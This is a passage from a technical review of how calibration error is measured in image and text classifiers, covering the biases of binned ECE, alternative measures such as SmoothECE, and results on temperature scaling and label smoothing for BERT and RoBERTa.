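For $a = 0.8$, this is about 0.064 with 25 predictions and 0.0064 with 2,500. If all the bins were like this one, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 6% on the small test set and 0.6% on the large one.

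Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same effect with realistic confidences. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were distributed like those of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and computed ECE on a million samples of 200 predictions each. The scores were systematically well above zero. The bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models. In a badly overconfident bin, chance makes the gap between confidence and accuracy larger about as often as smaller, so these errors mostly average out.

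Small calibration errors are therefore hard to detect with small test sets. In another of their simulations, detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable.

### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

The chance gaps also depend on accuracy, which matters when researchers ask whether better models are better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues derived the bias for the squared gap in a bin with $n_i$ predictions:

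$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n_i}\big(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A, C]\big)$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. The expression in brackets is the variance of $C - A$. The formula holds because the expected square of an average is the square of its expected value plus its variance.

In a narrow bin, $C$ barely varies, which leaves $a(1-a)/n_i$. This is largest at an accuracy of 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 1. In wider bins, the covariance also reduces the bias for models that give their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. Accurate models have less bias for both reasons.

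For scale, take a test set of 40,000 images, the number on which Minderer and colleagues measured ECE for ImageNet. If a perfectly calibrated model had the same accuracy in every bin, its expected ECE would be:

| Accuracy in every bin | 15 equal bins | 100 equal bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a family of ResNets that differed in size and pretraining, after temperature scaling. The relation was nearly linear, but its direction depended on the number of bins. With few bins, the more accurate models had higher ECE. Adding bins raised the ECE of the less accurate models more, until the trend reversed.

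This weakens claims about accuracy and calibration that depend on small differences in ECE. The contrast between LeNet and ResNet on CIFAR-100 still holds, because their 12-point difference in ECE is far larger than the bias could be. Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at ECE and classification error together. The set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed when a different version of ECE was used. Cross-entropy and the Brier score mostly picked out the same models.

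### Rankings under different versions of ECE

Nixon and colleagues tested how much the choice of calibration measure affects the ranking of recalibration methods. They applied eight methods to one CIFAR-10 network and ranked them by 32 versions of calibration error. The versions differed in the type of bins, whether they covered all classes or only the top answer, and three other choices. Six of the eight methods ranked first under at least one version.

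Temperature scaling ranked first under standard ECE, which uses bins of equal width. It fell to fifth when the only change was to put an equal number of predictions in each bin. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, and recalibrated networks on CIFAR-10 are often within a percentage point of each other, but many papers have claimed progress from differences that small.

Equal-width bins work poorly because accurate networks are usually very confident. Most predictions land in the top bin, where calibration errors can cancel, while the lower bins hold too few for a good estimate. If all predictions fall in one bin, ECE is just the difference between average confidence and accuracy. In Nixon and colleagues' experiments, rankings were also more stable with equal-mass bins when the number of bins varied from 10 to 50. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.59 with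 equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins.

Roelofs and colleagues came to the same conclusion from simulations based on ten image networks. Equal-mass bins had less bias than the more common equal-width bins on all three datasets. They also proposed choosing the number of bins by starting with two and adding more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This assumes that a sensible model isn't less accurate when it is more confident. This version of ECE identified the best of three correction methods for seven of the ten networks, while the usual version did so for three. They estimated which method was truly best from curves fitted to each network's outputs.

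Another remedy is to subtract the expected chance gap. Kumar and colleagues studied a correction from weather forecasting, which replaces the squared gap in each bin with

$$(\text{conf} - \text{acc})^2 - \frac{\text{acc}\,(1 - \text{acc})}{n - 1}$$

In the calibrated bin of 25 predictions above, chance adds an average of 0.0064 to the squared gap, and the correction subtracts the same amount on average. With the correction, the number of predictions needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that this correction and their own method were both better than the usual ECE, with the correction better for perfectly calibrated models and their method better for miscalibrated ones.

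The same simulations are relevant to comparisons between fields. The dataset influenced how confidences were distributed, and how accuracy varied with them, more than the network design did. The bias of ECE depends on both, so it changes when the data change, even if every paper uses the same 15 bins. All ten networks classified images, so the study does not estimate the bias on text.

### Measures without bins

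Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a model's predictions can greatly change its ECE, and better bins can't remove this defect. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, illustrate it with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 for label 1 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead outputs 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, it becomes very slightly more informative, but its exact ECE, computed without bins, jumps from 0 to 0.499. With equal-width bins, an odd number of bins puts both predictions in the middle bin, for an ECE of 0, while an even number separates them, for an ECE of 0.499.

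The paper proposes instead to measure a model's distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to its predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001. The paper also proves that no measure based only on predictions and labels can recover the distance exactly. Even the best possible ones can differ from it roughly quadratically, so a model at a distance of 0.01 might get a score nearer 0.1.

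Smooth calibration error is one of these best possible measures. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, define it as

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of 1. The function $\eta$ is a weight between $-1$ and 1 that can't change faster than the prediction does. The measure uses the weights that give the largest error. Without the limit on how fast they change, the weights could be $-1$ at 0.499 and 1 at 0.501, and the result would equal the ECE, 0.499. With the limit, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, so the result is about 0.0005.

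*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) offers a practical measure that replaces the bins with a moving average. At each confidence level, SmoothECE averages the differences between outcomes and predictions, giving nearby predictions more weight. It then averages the absolute values of the results. More smoothing never raises the score. The method uses the smoothing width that equals the resulting score, which a computer finds by trying widths and narrowing the range, as Lane explains. Worse calibration therefore leads to wider smoothing, and the researcher has no setting to choose. If the SmoothECE is 0.03, changing the predictions by at most 0.06 on average would make the model perfectly calibrated. These guarantees assume unlimited data, so a small test set still adds noise.

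Researchers don't always use the automatic width. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes it at 0.05 so that its results resemble those from bins of that width. The paper acknowledges that this weakens the guarantees somewhat. SmoothECE scores are therefore comparable only if their widths were set in the same way. SmoothECE also doesn't measure sharpness. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that, because of this, SmoothECE diagrams made histogram binning and isotonic regression harder to compare.

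It is less clear how much these defects matter for real networks. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) found that binned ECE nearly matched a smoothed version on models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The jump in the two-input example requires labels that change abruptly with tiny changes in confidence, which is probably rare on large image datasets. The choice between ECE and SmoothECE may therefore matter less in practice than the size of the test set.

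The exact distance from calibration is unlikely to become a standard score. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method probably does not exist. The number of samples needed to estimate it also grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, and the number of possible photographs or documents is enormous.

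### The number of classes and the error rate

Text benchmarks often have two or three classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. With $K$ classes, confidence is at least $1/K$, so a two-class sentiment model's predictions can fall in only eight of 15 equal-width bins. Equal-mass binning avoids empty bins, but 100 bins would cover half the confidence range for sentiment and nearly all of it for ImageNet.

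The minimum confidence also limits how underconfident a model can be. A two-class model with 90% accuracy can be underconfident by at most 0.4 on average, while a 1,000-class model with the same accuracy can be underconfident by almost 0.9. Both can be overconfident by at most 0.1 on average, because average overconfidence can't exceed the error rate.

Suppose a sentiment model has a 5% error rate and an ECE of 3%, while an ImageNet model has a 25% error rate and an ECE of 6%, and both are overconfident throughout. The text model looks better calibrated, but its ECE is 60% of its error rate, compared with 24% for the image model. This ratio becomes unreliable when errors are rare. On a test set of 2,000 documents, a perfectly calibrated model with 98% accuracy in each of 15 bins would have an ECE of about 1% by chance alone, which is half its error rate.

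ECE also covers a smaller share of the output when there are more classes, because it uses only the confidence in the top answer. With two classes, that confidence determines the other probability, but with 1,000 classes, ECE leaves out the other 999 probabilities. Nixon and colleagues computed ECE separately for each class and averaged the results. On ImageNet, histogram binning reduced a network's ordinary ECE from 6.7% to 1.5%, but reduced the class-by-class average only from 22.4% to 18.1%.

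The second pair of figures probably overstates the remaining error. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images include only 50 per class, so each bin holds very few once they are divided up. On tasks with many classes, researchers must therefore either ignore most of the model's output or accept very noisy measurements of it.

### When annotators disagree

All of these measures assume that each answer is either right or wrong. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) object in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that many language tasks have no single right answer. Their example is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People often disagree about the answer, but datasets usually keep only the majority label.

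They used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human votes for each sentence pair. They imagined an "oracle" that outputs the exact vote shares, and compared it with RoBERTa, a pretrained text model that they had fine-tuned on the task:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Mean distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, temperature scaled | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

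The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1. Its average confidence is 0.75 because the votes are split, and ECE counts the difference as error. The last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares, averaged over sentence pairs. By this measure the oracle is perfect, and temperature scaling helps RoBERTa much less than it does by ECE. The authors conclude that researchers should compare models with the distribution of human votes on each item.

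The oracle's poor score depends on what counts as a right answer. Suppose the votes on a pair split 60, 30 and 10, and the oracle gives the leading label a probability of 0.60. That label always matches the majority, but it matches a randomly chosen annotator only 60% of the time. If each test label were one random annotator's vote, the oracle would be perfectly calibrated under the usual definition. Researchers can therefore accept the criticism of majority labels and still use ECE, as long as the test labels are individual votes.

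Majority labels are also sometimes the right target. Someone who wants to predict a panel's verdict needs the probability of that verdict, and in this example 0.60 is too low. When a question has a definite answer and annotators disagree through carelessness, a model should not reproduce their votes. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that real disagreement is hard to separate from noise, but argue that ChaosNLI's strict quality control makes noise an unlikely explanation for the disagreement in that dataset.

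The effect is also unusually large in ChaosNLI, because the dataset contains only pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. If a fifth of a dataset were like this and annotators were unanimous on the rest, the oracle's ECE would be 0.05 instead of 0.25. That is still larger than many of the differences researchers report between models.

The proposed replacement also measures more than calibration. A model that gives every item the overall class frequencies is calibrated, but its predictions would be far from the votes on most items. The measure also needs many votes per item, which most datasets lack. If each item had only one vote, a model would minimize its expected distance by putting all its probability on the most likely label, so the measure would reward overconfidence.

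Images can be ambiguous too. A photograph of a desk may also show a lamp, and the 300 million images in JFT-300, a pretraining dataset, have an average of 1.26 labels each. The effect on ECE depends on how the labels were made. Majority labels on ambiguous items make a model look underconfident when its confidence matches the vote shares, and they can hide real overconfidence in other models. Random labelling mistakes make models look overconfident instead. If 5% of test labels are wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time will seem right only about 94% of the time, and a confidence of 0.99 will look too high.

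### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of image and text models should use the same type and number of bins and the same number of test predictions. If one test set is larger, researchers can draw random subsets of it. They can also estimate how much of a score is due to chance. To do this, they keep the model's confidences but randomly mark each answer right or wrong, with the probability of "right" equal to the model's confidence in that answer. They then compute ECE and repeat the process many times. The average is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would get. An observed score close to this average is not evidence of miscalibration.

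Error rates and numbers of classes are harder to match. An image study can use only a few classes, but this also changes the difficulty of the task, so studies should report the error rate with every ECE. The signed average of confidence minus accuracy shows whether two models with the same ECE are both overconfident, both underconfident, or one of each on average. Reporting results before and after temperature scaling separates general overconfidence or underconfidence from calibration errors that rescaling can't remove. The image and text labels should either both be single votes or both be majority votes.

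Comparing calibration scores doesn't isolate the effect of images or text if the models also differ in training, as a pretrained text model and an image network trained from scratch do. The same problem arises if one model is tested on familiar data and the other under distribution shift. For language models, researchers must also specify which measure of confidence they use, because the probability a model assigns to a token can differ from the percentage it writes.

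Developers of recent language models rarely publish the calibration results needed for a comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked public reports on nine models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They add that researchers who do report ECE seldom justify their choice of bins. Most benchmarks already score each answer as right or wrong, so developers would only need to record the model's confidence in each answer.

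## 2019 to 2020: Pretrained transformers prove well calibrated on text classification

The CIFAR networks that Guo and colleagues found overconfident were trained from random weights on one small dataset. By 2019 many developers started instead from a network pretrained on a larger dataset, but it was not clear how much this helped. Kaiming He, Girshick and Dollár had argued in 2018 that an image network trained from scratch for long enough becomes just as accurate, so pretraining mostly saves time. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pretraining also improves calibration, which can't be seen by comparing accuracy.

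They trained 40-layer Wide ResNets in two ways. Some learned CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) from scratch. The others first learned a shrunken copy of ImageNet and then had a short period of fine-tuning on the same three datasets. The calibration errors, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Mean gap, from scratch | Mean gap, pretrained | RMS gap, from scratch | RMS gap, pretrained |
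|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

The RMS gap is the root-mean-square difference between confidence and accuracy. The mean gap is expected calibration error (ECE) with bins of 100 predictions. Pretraining at least halved both measures on every dataset. The true improvement may be larger, because bins this small add noise. A perfectly calibrated bin of 100 predictions with an accuracy of 0.8 shows a gap of about 3 points by chance, so much of the error left in the pretrained networks could be noise.

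Pretraining improved calibration even when the pretraining images showed different things from the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes from the pretraining data before testing on Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, pretraining on photographs of places gave an RMS gap of 3.1%, close to the 2.9% from pretraining on ImageNet.

The two groups also differed in how they were trained on the task. The pretrained networks were fine-tuned for only 10 or 20 epochs at a low learning rate, while the others trained for 100 epochs and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Overconfidence tends to grow late in training, so the short fine-tuning may explain part of the benefit. In practice, short training goes with pretraining, because a network needs pretraining to reach good accuracy in ten epochs.

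### BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks

Since 2018 the most accurate text classifiers had been pretrained transformers, networks that compute the representation of each word from all the other words in the text at once. Google's BERT learned to predict hidden words in a large body of text. Facebook's RoBERTa has much the same design but was trained for longer on more text. To turn either into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the whole network on labelled examples. The classifier's confidence is its highest softmax probability, as in an image classifier.

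These models had over a hundred million parameters, so the 2017 results on depth and width suggested that they would be badly overconfident. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested this on three tasks. For each task they fine-tuned on one dataset and tested both on held-out examples from it and on a second dataset of a different kind:

- **Natural language inference** (three classes). As in ChaosNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The training data came from SNLI, and the shifted test set, MNLI, covers several other kinds of writing.
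- **Paraphrase detection** (two classes). The model decides whether two sentences mean the same. It learned from pairs of questions on the website Quora (QQP) and then faced pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- **Commonsense reasoning** (four options). The model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The training set was SWAG. The shifted test set, HellaSWAG, has wrong continuations chosen to fool pretrained models.

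For comparison they trained two smaller networks, Decomposable Attention (DA), with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM, with 4 million. BERT and RoBERTa have 110 million each by the paper's count. ECE used ten bins, and every figure is an average over five training runs. The ratio of ECE to error rate is added here:

| Training data → shifted test | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE ÷ error | Accuracy under shift (%) | ECE under shift (%) |
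|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | DA | 84.63 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 57.12 | 8.79 |
| | ESIM | 88.32 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 60.91 | 12.78 |
| | BERT | 90.04 | 2.54 | 0.26 | 73.52 | 7.03 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.23 | 1.93 | 0.22 | 78.79 | 3.62 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | DA | 85.85 | 3.37 | 0.24 | 83.36 | 9.79 |
| | ESIM | 87.75 | 3.65 | 0.30 | 84.00 | 8.38 |
| | BERT | 90.27 | 2.71 | 0.28 | 87.63 | 8.51 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.11 | 2.33 | 0.26 | 86.72 | 9.55 |
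| SWAG → HellaSWAG | DA | 46.80 | 5.98 | 0.11 | 32.48 | 40.37 |
| | ESIM | 52.09 | 7.01 | 0.15 | 32.08 | 19.57 |
| | BERT | 79.40 | 2.49 | 0.12 | 34.48 | 12.62 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.45 | 1.76 | 0.10 | 41.68 | 11.93 |

On data similar to their training data, both transformers had an ECE below 3% on every task, compared with 16.5% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 and 6.6% and 8.0% for two of the small text networks of 2017. The largest models in the study were also the most accurate, so size and high accuracy did not come with poor calibration in this case.

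The advantage over the smaller networks is less clear. On SNLI, DA had the lowest ECE of the four models. On QQP and SWAG, the transformers had lower ECE, but they also made fewer errors, and the ratio of ECE to error was about the same for all four. Pretraining therefore made models more accurate, and it increased their overconfidence relative to their error rate only on SNLI.

Under distribution shift, the transformers were better calibrated on two of the three tasks. The biggest gap was on HellaSWAG, where DA had an ECE of 40% and RoBERTa had an ECE of 12%, which is still poor. DA answered 32% of the HellaSWAG questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%.

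On TwitterPPDB, ESIM was marginally better calibrated than BERT and more clearly better than RoBERTa. All four models scored between 8.4% and 9.8%, despite large differences in size and training. The test data may partly explain this. The dataset labels tweets as paraphrases if they link to the same web page. Some of those labels must be wrong, and wrong test labels make any model look overconfident.

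### How stable the figures are

Desai and Durrett made each test set from half of the dataset's development data. They used the other half to decide when to stop training, and an appendix reports ECE on it too. In per cent, the two halves compare as follows:

| Dataset | BERT, test half | BERT, other half | RoBERTa, test half | RoBERTa, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 1.18 |
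| QQP | 2.71 | 4.68 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 3.02 |
| MNLI | 7.03 | 8.18 | 3.62 | 1.41 |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 11.30 | 9.55 | 9.57 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 2.24 | 11.93 | 5.71 |

On familiar data, ECE differs by up to 2 points between the two halves. The transformers still look fairly well calibrated on either half, but finer rankings are unreliable. The paper reports that RoBERTa always had a lower ECE than BERT on familiar data, which is false on the other half of SWAG. On SNLI, DA's ECE was 0.9 points lower than RoBERTa's, a gap not much larger than the difference between RoBERTa's own two scores. The paper's remark that ESIM, the more complex of the small networks, was worse calibrated than DA is also weakly supported. ESIM had the higher ECE on all three tasks, but by only 0.3 points on two of them.

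RoBERTa's accuracy was 41.7% on one half of HellaSWAG and 59.0% on the other. Chance doesn't explain this gap, because random halves of about 5,000 questions each should rarely differ by more than 2 points. Unless the appendix has an error, the two halves must contain different kinds of questions, so the 12% that later papers quote for HellaSWAG describes only one part of the dataset.

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, repeated the RoBERTa experiments on the same test halves. Their ECEs were 2.21% on SNLI, 2.44% on QQP and 1.38% on SWAG, all within 0.4 points of the 2020 results. Under distribution shift, their ECEs were 4.06% on MNLI, 10.09% on TwitterPPDB and 8.80% on HellaSWAG. Only the HellaSWAG figure differs much from the 2020 result.

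He et al. cite the 2020 study as evidence that fine-tuned language models are overconfident, although its abstract calls the models calibrated on in-domain data. The fitted temperatures show that both descriptions are defensible.

### Temperature scaling on familiar and shifted data

Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature for each model on the development half of the familiar data, by trying values from 0.01 to 5 and comparing calibration error. (Guo and colleagues had minimized cross-entropy loss instead.) They then applied the same temperature to both test sets. The table also lists the temperature that would have suited the shifted data, which they fitted separately:

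| Model | Training data → shifted test | Temperature, familiar | Temperature, shifted | ECE on familiar data, before → after | ECE under shift, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI → MNLI | 1.20 | 1.41 | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.03 → 3.61 |
| BERT | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 1.34 | 2.91 | 2.71 → 0.97 | 8.51 → 7.15 |
| BERT | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 0.99 | 3.61 | 2.49 → 0.85 | 12.62 → 12.83 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI → MNLI | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.93 → 0.84 | 3.62 → 1.46 |
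| RoBERTa | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 1.39 | 2.79 | 2.33 → 0.88 | 9.55 → 7.86 |
| RoBERTa | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 1.10 | 2.77 | 1.76 → 0.76 | 11.93 → 11.22 |

On familiar data, five of the six temperatures are above 1, so the transformers were slightly overconfident. Rescaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE to between 0.76% and 0.88%. With test sets of 5,000 to 20,000 examples, little of the remaining error can be distinguished from chance.

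Under distribution shift, the success of temperature scaling depended on how close the best temperature for the new data was to the one fitted on the original data. For RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, so the SNLI temperature also removed most of the calibration error on MNLI. The best temperature on HellaSWAG was 2.77, and the SWAG temperature of 1.10 hardly reduced the error there. A developer needs labelled examples of the new kind of data to find the right temperature.

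The table lists a temperature of 0.99 for BERT on SWAG, but that can't have reduced ECE from 2.49% to 0.85%, because it changes any confidence by well under one point. Perhaps 0.99 is an average over runs, some of which needed higher confidence and some lower.

### Label smoothing

The other correction in the study acts during training. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which give the correct class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves a small share $\alpha$ of the probability to the other classes:

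$$t_k = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha & \text{if } k \text{ is the correct class} \\[2pt] \dfrac{\alpha}{K-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Desai and Durrett used, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

This changes what the network learns in two ways. First, it stops the logits from growing without limit, as they can with hard labels. The loss on an example is now lowest when the output equals the target, here a confidence of 0.9. The correct class's logit then exceeds the others by $\ln(0.9/0.05)$, or about 2.9, and any larger difference raises the loss.

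The second effect is a bias. Suppose that, for inputs of a certain kind, the first of three classes is correct 70% of the time. Its target is 0.9 in those cases and 0.05 in the rest, so the output with the lowest expected loss is the average target:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.645$$

A network that fits the data perfectly therefore reports 0.645 where the truth is 0.70. In general, a true probability $p$ becomes

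$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}(1-p)$$

which lowers every probability above $1/K$. The loss is proper for the smoothed labels but not for the real ones. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, derive the equivalent result for a slightly different version of smoothing and conclude that it encourages lower confidence on all samples, whether the model is overconfident on them or not.

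The effect on ECE, in per cent and without temperature scaling, was:

| Test set | BERT, hard labels | BERT, smoothed | RoBERTa, hard labels | RoBERTa, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 6.38 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 6.11 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 7.03 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 4.50 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 8.51 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.62 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 2.14 |

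Label smoothing made calibration worse in all six comparisons on familiar data and better in five of the six under shift. The bias explains most of the increase in calibration error on familiar data. If RoBERTa was slightly overconfident throughout with hard labels, applying the formula to its average confidence gives underconfidence of about 7.0 points on SNLI, 6.4 on QQP and 6.1 on SWAG, compared with measured ECEs of 6.4, 6.1 and 8.8. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (2022) plotted confidence against accuracy on QQP and also found that smoothing made models underconfident on some examples with high predicted probabilities.

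Under shift the models were overconfident, so lowering their confidence helped. But on HellaSWAG, the bias can't explain all of the improvement. With hard labels, RoBERTa's average confidence was about 54% and its accuracy was 42%. The formula would lower 54% to 50%, leaving a gap of 8 points rather than the observed 2. The limit on logit growth probably accounts for the remaining improvement, since it also keeps a network from producing very large logits on unfamiliar inputs.

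Smoothing is still an imprecise way to correct for shift, because the developer chooses $\alpha$ before knowing how overconfident the model will be on new data. On MNLI, where RoBERTa's confidence was off by only 3.6 points, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 was too much. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than smoothing on MNLI for both models.

Desai and Durrett also applied temperature scaling to the smoothed models, and ECE rose in all six cases, for example from 6.38% to 8.70% for RoBERTa on SNLI. A temperature below 1 should have raised the models' confidence and corrected most of their underconfidence on familiar data. The increase is hard to explain if they chose the temperature by its calibration error on similar data, because the options included a temperature of 1, which changes nothing. The result is therefore poor evidence that smoothed models can't be recalibrated.

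### Smoothing in image and translation models

A year earlier, smoothing had looked much better. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared it with temperature scaling on two image datasets and on English-to-German translation. For translation they measured the calibration of each next-token prediction, given the correct translation up to that point. They reported these ECEs, in per cent:

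| Dataset | Network | Hard labels | Temperature scaling (temperature) | Label smoothing (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 15.0 | 2.1 (1.9) | 2.4 (0.05) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 7.1 | 2.2 (1.4) | 3.5 (0.1) |
| English–German | transformer | 5.6 | 1.8 (1.13) | 1.9 (0.1) |

All of these tests used familiar data, on which smoothing had harmed BERT and RoBERTa. The smoothing strengths are not quite comparable, because Müller and colleagues spread the share over all $K$ classes, while Desai and Durrett leave out the correct one. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) shows how to convert between the two versions. A strength of 0.1 in Müller and colleagues' version equals 0.067 in Desai and Durrett's with three classes and 0.05 with two. With 1,000 classes there is almost no difference.

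The more important difference is how overconfident the networks were to begin with. On CIFAR-100 the ResNet was overconfident by 15 points, and smoothing removed at least 12 of them. The bias from a strength of 0.05 accounts for only about 4, so most of the benefit must have come from limiting the logits. BERT and RoBERTa had at most three epochs of fine-tuning and were overconfident by only 2 or 3 points, so smoothing had little excess to remove and the bias dominated. The same method thus helped one group and hurt the other mainly because of how the networks had been trained, and a difference between text and images isn't needed to explain the results. The translation model supports this reading, since it also worked on text and smoothing improved its ECE.

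In translation, label smoothing improved both ECE and output quality, but the model trained on hard labels had lower cross-entropy loss at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried.

Label smoothing can also make confidence less useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing and discarded predictions with low confidence. Smoothing sometimes raised accuracy slightly when they kept every prediction. But when they allowed an error rate of only 1% among the predictions they kept, they had to discard nearly all of the smoothed networks' predictions. They attribute this to smoothing suppressing the highest logit more strongly when the prediction is likely to be right, which brings the confidence of right predictions closer to that of wrong ones.

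Researchers have nevertheless returned to the method for large language models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), for example, proposes using it to reduce the overconfidence that appears during instruction tuning.

### What changed besides pretraining

Desai and Durrett attribute the transformers' calibration to pretraining, and they take RoBERTa's lower ECE as a sign that better pretraining gives better calibration. Their comparison can't establish this, because BERT and RoBERTa also had different architectures from DA and ESIM and were at least 27 times as large. The smaller networks also had some pretraining, since both used GloVe word vectors, which were learned from a large collection of text.

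The translation model of Müller and colleagues suggests that a text transformer can be close to calibrated without pretraining. It was trained from scratch and needed a temperature of only 1.13, about the same as RoBERTa on SNLI. The evidence is weak, though, because translation is a very different task from classification.

The contrast with the image networks of 2017 has even more possible causes. The text tasks had two to four classes, while CIFAR-100 has 100. The transformers went through their training examples, about 549,000 for SNLI and 364,000 for QQP, at most three times, while the ResNet on CIFAR-100 went through 45,000 images hundreds of times. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained image networks and then fine-tuned them briefly, the mean gaps fell to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on CIFAR-100, about the same as RoBERTa's 1.8% to 2.3%. Although the bins were different, the image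 networks trained this way evidently had calibration errors closer to BERT's.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers need to fine-tune the same transformer from pretrained weights and again from random ones. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) later made this comparison with RoBERTa and T5, another pretrained text model. Pretraining lowered ECE on film reviews and on news articles sorted into four topics, but made almost no difference on MNLI or on questions sorted into ten topics.

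## 2020 to 2023: How model size and fine-tuning affect calibration on text

Desai and Durrett tested BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained transformers of about the same size, on three tasks. Both had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 3% on data similar to their training data. Over the next three years, other groups varied model size, the amount of training data and the length of fine-tuning, and found ECEs from about 1% to 17% on this kind of data.

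### Larger and smaller transformers

*On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) compared five sizes of BERT with the same design and pretraining data. The smallest, Tiny, has 2 layers and 4 million parameters, and the standard one, Base, has 12 layers and 110 million. The paper also tested ALBERT, which has as many layers as Base but uses the same weights in each, so it has only 12 million parameters. Dan and Roth fine-tuned every model for two to four epochs, choosing the number by accuracy on held-out data.

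The table gives ECE in per cent on familiar data, with the ratio of ECE to error rate added. SST-2 consists of film reviews, and in CoLA the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Dataset | Training examples | Tiny, ECE | Tiny, ECE ÷ error | Base, ECE | Base, ECE ÷ error | ALBERT, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549,368 | 2.61 | 0.15 | 2.70 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 3.61 | 0.12 | 4.72 | 0.30 | 3.29 |
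| QQP | 363,871 | 3.06 | 0.19 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 4.49 | 0.22 | 8.07 | 0.86 | 4.73 |
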